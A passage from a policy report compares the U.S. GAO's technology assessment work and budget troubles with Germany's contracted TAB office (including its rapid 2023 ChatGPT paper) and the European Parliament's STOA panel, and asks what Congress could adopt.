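The claim is convincing for short reports and consultation, but not for horizon scanning. STAA gave technical advice more than 90 times in 2024, and senior GAO officials contacted over 150 members who held no committee leadership post. By then, GAO had published only one horizon-scanning report, which covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second came out in April 2026 and covered brain implants, general-purpose robots and orbital debris. Seven years after NAPA identified the gap, GAO had not published a horizon-scanning report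 on AI itself.

GAO's other great advantage is its reputation, although most of that comes from auditing. In The Hill, Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, answered a critic of Congress's technical capacity partly by citing a return of $158 for every dollar in GAO's budget, a figure that covers the whole agency. The recent laws that Brown credits to GAO's work deal with matters such as Medicaid and payments to dead people, and Brown names none that grew out of a technology assessment. Such assessments may well have influenced members, but GAO mostly reports how many it has produced, which does not show that anyone used them.

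GAO's audit culture is harder to judge. Graves and Schuman doubted in 2019 that GAO could adapt to questions of values and long-range foresight, and NAPA itself wanted GAO to change its operating policies to suit technology assessment. The cybersecurity assessment somewhat supports that worry, because several of its options, such as checking a tool's output, basing purchases on risk and appointing a senior privacy official, are what an auditor would tell any agency. But audit habits also produce careful fact-checking, and Congress trusts GAO because of it.

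The strongest argument against relying on GAO is political. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, defended deep cuts to GAO's budget in 2025 as a way to curb its "self-directed, liberal initiatives" (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*). GAO had angered Republicans by investigating whether the Trump administration was illegally withholding money that Congress had appropriated. The dispute did not involve technology assessments, but they would have lost funding too, and many of them are self-directed. A board like OTA's could at least show that both parties had agreed to a study, though having one did not save OTA.

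Congress could fix some of these problems within GAO. The draft Tech FUTURES Act from the NSCEB would guarantee STAA's staff "complete research independence," give the team its own line in GAO's budget request and make horizon scanning a legal duty. The draft would not create a board, and it authorizes only $13.4 million a year. At GAO's average staff cost, that would pay for about 60 people, roughly a third of the team GAO projected for 2025.

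### GAO's own budget

The case for using GAO assumes that Congress will keep paying for it. For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) proposed $415.4 million, down from $811.9 million. Duffany reports that Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned that the agency would have to "stop all technical assistance," and officials feared that technology assessment would end. Duffany's group, which campaigns for OTA, used the proposed cut as an argument for reviving the office. Senate appropriators rejected the cut, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), and the final law kept GAO at $811.9 million.

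GAO's staff shrank under a flat budget because pay and benefits kept rising. Its fiscal 2027 request would increase funding by 5.9% but support 3,210 full-time positions, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. In FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*, Brown says the losses may delay the start of new studies.

GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes more technology assessments, closer scrutiny of AI regulation and faster hiring of AI specialists, according to Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO rates its own use of AI as "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three grades, in all five areas it measures.

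Whether GAO can afford the specialists depends on its budget, which Congress has not settled. In May 2026 the House committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, a cut of about a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on November 12. The next day Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported a proposed increase of nearly 6%, about what GAO had requested. Stopgap funding runs only through December 11, according to Smith (2026) in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*.

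## How the German and European parliaments assess AI

OTA was an agency of Congress, as GAO still is, and Congress can cut its own agencies' budgets in any year. The Bundestag, Germany's national parliament, hires a research institute on a five-year contract to do its technology assessments. A panel of European Parliament members orders studies from outside contractors.

The creation of OTA started the German debate about technology assessment in 1972 and 1973, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, but the Bundestag did not vote for its own office until 1989. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) opened in 1990 and is still operating three decades after its American model closed.

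### An office on contract

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a public research university, runs TAB, as it and its predecessor have since 1990. The Bundestag puts the contract out to tender, and in June 2023 its research committee voted unanimously to keep KIT until August 2028. KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) reports that TAB has a budget of about €2.6 million a year and a team of ten researchers. The budget also pays two partner organizations and the outside experts who write reports for TAB.

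TAB finished eight full studies and six short ones in 2024 and 2025, or seven a year. GAO's much larger STAA team averaged fewer assessments a year between 2019 and early 2025, although it also carries out audits. The comparison overstates TAB's productivity, because partners and outside experts who are not counted among its ten researchers do part of the work.

According to the data handbook of the Bundestag (2025), parliament placed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) outside its own administration to use expertise that Germany already had, keep the administration flexible and make it harder for parties to influence the findings. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) appoints TAB's director after consulting the research committee. Neither KIT nor the Bundestag may give the director or the staff instructions about their work for parliament.

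Unlike OTA, TAB also has some protection from elections, because of its contract. Germany elected a new Bundestag early, in February 2025, when the contract still had three and a half years to run. The election still interrupted TAB's work, because the members who steer it did not resume their monthly meetings until September 2025.

### From proposal to published report

Any Bundestag committee or parliamentary group (the formal bloc of a party's members) may propose a study. This gives the opposition a right it did not have at OTA. An individual member has to persuade a committee or group first.

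According to TAB's *Working method*, the staff then write an opinion on whether and how they could research each proposed topic. Next, the rapporteurs for technology assessment, one member of the research committee from each parliamentary group, discuss the proposals with TAB and agree on a list by consensus. The full committee makes the final decision. In 2026 committees and groups put forward about 50 proposals, and on June 24 the committee approved 12 studies. TAB will also write short briefs on six other topics.

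TAB's researchers review the literature and hold workshops, often with companies, public authorities and civil society groups. For central questions they ask the committee to let them commission outside reports. They then write the final report themselves and, like OTA's staff, set out options for parliament.

The rapporteurs review and comment on the finished report, and recommend whether the committee should accept it and publish it as an official Bundestag paper. The committees responsible for the subject then debate it, according to Leichsenring's *Technikfolgenanalysen und Technikfolgenabschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag*. For most full studies, TAB also publishes a four-page summary in German and English.

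Under the consensus rule, the rapporteur of even the smallest group can hold up a study or a report. This could slow TAB down or push it toward uncontroversial topics. Kai Gehring, who chaired the committee until 2025, defended the rule by saying it lets the parties argue about a technology "on a common factual basis." The rule also partly addresses the worry that TAB, as a contractor, will try to please the client who decides on its renewal. Because every group has a say over its reports, TAB would gain little by pleasing only the majority.

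### The ChatGPT paper

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. About ten weeks later, on February 10, 2023, the research committee asked TAB to examine the technical, social and ethical effects of ChatGPT and similar systems, with a focus on education, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The committee wanted the results for a public hearing in April. TAB published the resulting paper on April 21, ten weeks after the request.

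TAB had to give up some of its usual method to work this fast. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) explains that there was no time to commission outside reports. Little research on ChatGPT went beyond technical questions, so the paper relied more than usual on online media and social networks. Albrecht also held two online workshops with other technology assessment experts, the first of them nine days before the committee's formal request. He says that collecting knowledge and critical questions quickly took priority over well-established evidence.

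The paper covers evidence up to March 24, with a few later additions. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model, ten days before that date without publishing its technical details, so much of the technical chapter describes an older model.

Albrecht found that language models could partly automate work with text and computer code, including in occupations that earlier automation had hardly touched. They could also make translation and simplified texts cheaper, which would help people who struggle with official language. But the models often got facts wrong, and their fluent style and lack of sources made the errors hard to notice. People also tend to accept a machine's output uncritically. Albrecht concluded that responsible use was limited to tasks where the user could judge the result or where accuracy mattered less.

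Other risks included disinformation, more effective phishing and discrimination learned from biased training data. Albrecht judged that the countermeasures then available, such as software for detecting AI-written text, did not work well enough. In schools, teachers hoped for relief from routine work but feared cheating and the loss of basic skills. Development was also becoming concentrated in a few wealthy companies while public research institutions lost ground. The paper also described a case in the Bundestag itself, where someone had used ChatGPT on the answer to a member's written question and the member learned of it only afterwards.

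The paper was weakest on what parliament should do. Albrecht focused more on identifying questions for further study than on concrete policy options because the technology was so new. In the closing chapter, Albrecht described transparency about data and models, labels for AI-generated content and protection of users' data as especially urgent. Albrecht also suggested that Germany check existing law for gaps while the European Union finished negotiating its AI Act, but did not say which gaps to close first.

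The committee held its hearing on April 26, five days after publication. The agenda of the Bundestag (2023) lists Albrecht among the experts, along with Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. Members had three working days to read about 75 pages, which began with a five-page summary. The paper clearly met a need the committee had expressed, on the date it had set. That is good evidence that members used the paper to prepare a debate, but not that they changed a law because of it.

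### TAB's AI studies since then

The ChatGPT paper was part of a longer TAB project on AI in education that was already under way in February 2023. In its May 2026 activity report, TAB (2026) still expected to finish the project that year. TAB had produced a broad survey in ten weeks, but had already spent more than three years on a thorough study of one field.

TAB has since added a short format called TA-Kompakt for questions that parliament needs answered sooner. One of these studies examines deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio that AI has fabricated or altered. It looks for gaps in the law and discusses what engineers, governments and civil society could do about harmful uses. TAB presented it to the committee in December 2025. Another covers software that analyzes data about public employees. It recommends setting clear criteria, involving staff councils early and imposing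 strict ethical limits to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Finished, presented to the committee in December 2025 |
| Analysis of data on public employees | Finished |
| AI in education | Due in 2026 |
| AI in decentralized power systems | Commissioned in 2024 or 2025 |
| Biotechnology and AI, including the risk of biological weapons | Commissioned in 2024 or 2025 |
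| AI agents | Approved in June 2026 |
| AI in healthcare | Approved in June 2026 |
| AI in culture, the media and the humanities | Approved in June 2026 |

Most of these studies cover AI's effects on one part of society, such as schools or hospitals, which suits a parliament whose committees each handle one subject. The studies of AI agents and biological weapons are closer to the questions about advanced AI that Congress is now considering.

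Members still have to wait for studies in the short format to begin. TAB says it will carry out the 12 studies approved in June 2026 one after another until the end of 2027, so a member whose group proposed the study of AI agents that spring may wait a year and a half for it. TAB earlier published a ten-page brief on "large action models," which it defined as agents that combine rule-based and neural learning to operate software on their own. That definition already looks narrow, because many agents now in use are language models with access to software tools.

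TAB's researchers are also testing whether generative AI can speed up their work. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examines what these tools mean for an office that advises parliament. TAB published guidelines for its staff in 2025. When TAB and the rapporteurs talked about the guidelines, they discussed whether TAB's judgment would stay independent and nonpartisan.

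### The European Parliament's panel

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) dates from 1987. The initials stand for its older name, Scientific and Technological Options Assessment. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)* describes a panel of 28 members, nominated by 12 of the Parliament's permanent committees. The Panel decides on all of STOA's activities and is politically responsible for them. Any member of the Parliament may take part in its meetings, but only Panel members vote, according to STOA's *History and mission*.

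The Panel's members propose projects. Under STOA's rules, one of its main tasks is to advise the Parliament's committees. Staff of the European Parliamentary Research Service act as the secretariat.

Smaller parties are less assured of a say in STOA than in TAB. Filote and Furman (2024) report that the Panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German member of the center-right group, as chair in October 2024. The two vice-chairs come from the center-left and liberal groups, and the vice-president of the Parliament responsible for STOA is also from the center-left. Three of the Parliament's eight groups therefore hold all four leading posts. In the Bundestag, each group has its own rapporteur.

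Outside contractors have written STOA's studies. CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's Scientific and Technological Options Assessment unit* describes an older set of rules that required a public call for tenders and a team from scientific institutions in several member states. Before that, the Parliament kept a list of interested bidders, which it renewed every three years. Open tenders let more researchers compete, and members from many countries can more easily trust a multinational team. But each tender takes time, and the contractors take their knowledge with them when the project ends. TAB also buys outside reports, but its own researchers write the final text and stay to answer questions.

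In February 2020, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, STOA's Panel put "artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies" first among its priorities. On November 24, 2022, six days before the release of ChatGPT, it decided to concentrate on three subjects, including digitalization and AI. The Panel could therefore have had studies ready when members began amending the AI Act, but its list of priorities is not evidence that members used them. Checking would require comparing the amendments with the studies' proposals, and even where they matched, the idea could have come from the companies, campaigners and academics who were also lobbying on the law.

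TAB and STOA belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which links more than 20 such bodies. In 2024, its members wrote a joint report on AI and democracy that covered elections, the use of AI in parliaments and government, and democratic control of the technology. TAB wrote the chapter on Germany and gave the Bundestag a German version of the summary.

### Do members use the reports?

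The best figures on the use of TAB's reports come from the Bundestag's data handbook, which counts the committees that deliberated on them. Between 2010 and 2016, committees took the lead on a TAB report 24 times. The economics committee led ten times, more often than the research committee, which oversees TAB. Other committees joined the deliberations 133 times, an average of five or six per report. In all, 22 committees dealt with at least one report.

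Erica Goldman's criticism of OTA therefore applies less to TAB, whose reports regularly reach members who had no part in requesting them. But committees routinely deal with official papers, and the handbook does not record how long they spent on a report or what they did next. Its figures also stop in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In early 2023 the full Bundestag also debated some of TAB's reports, including those on data mining and on how algorithms in digital media influence public opinion. Members evidently thought these subjects worth their time, but holding a debate doesn't mean a report changed anyone's position.

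TAB's website had about 50,000 visitors in 2024 and over 75,000 in 2025, and studies of AI and digital technology were among the most downloaded. TAB concedes that these figures cannot show how closely anyone read the reports. They also do not separate members of parliament from students, journalists and other visitors. TAB and KIT aim to make the work more visible both inside and outside the Bundestag, which suggests they think too few members know it.

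The direct evaluations of TAB are old and come from people involved in its work for the Bundestag. In 1997, TAB published a review of how the Bundestag received and used its reports. The Bundestag's research committee (2002) later published a report on its own experience with TAB. Both predate today's AI, so they don't cover how members use advice on it.

The contract renewals are stronger evidence that members value the reports. The committee could have hired someone else in 2018 and 2023, but it chose KIT unanimously both times. Members who found the reports useless or biased could easily have objected. Still, €2.6 million is a small sum for a national parliament, and members may approve a cheap service they rarely use.

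### What would not transfer to Congress

In parliamentary systems such as Germany's, ministries draft most of the bills that become law, and the governing parties usually pass them. An assessment can therefore affect a law by reaching civil servants before parliament sees the bill. Outside AI, TAB says that its work on recycled materials contributed to talks among ministries on a national strategy, and that its report on cybersecurity in the food supply led to discussions with federal and state authorities. In the European Union, the Commission has a near monopoly on proposing laws, so the Parliament mostly amends the Commission's proposals.

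Members of Congress introduce their own bills, and their committees rewrite them. Both need help with definitions, thresholds and exceptions, often within days. TAB's published list of services does not include help with drafting, which H.R. 5055 would make part of the American office's work. If Congress copied TAB, it would get good background reports but would still have to find drafting help elsewhere.

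The consensus rule might not work well in Congress either. German parliamentary groups usually vote together, so one rapporteur can speak for a whole party with some confidence. A member of Congress on OTA's Board could not promise that colleagues would accept a study.

The five-year contract looks easier to adopt, because Congress already pays the National Academies for studies. It would help most in the first years after a change of majority, when OTA proved most vulnerable. But an American contract would still depend on appropriations, so a new majority could end it by refusing to fund it.
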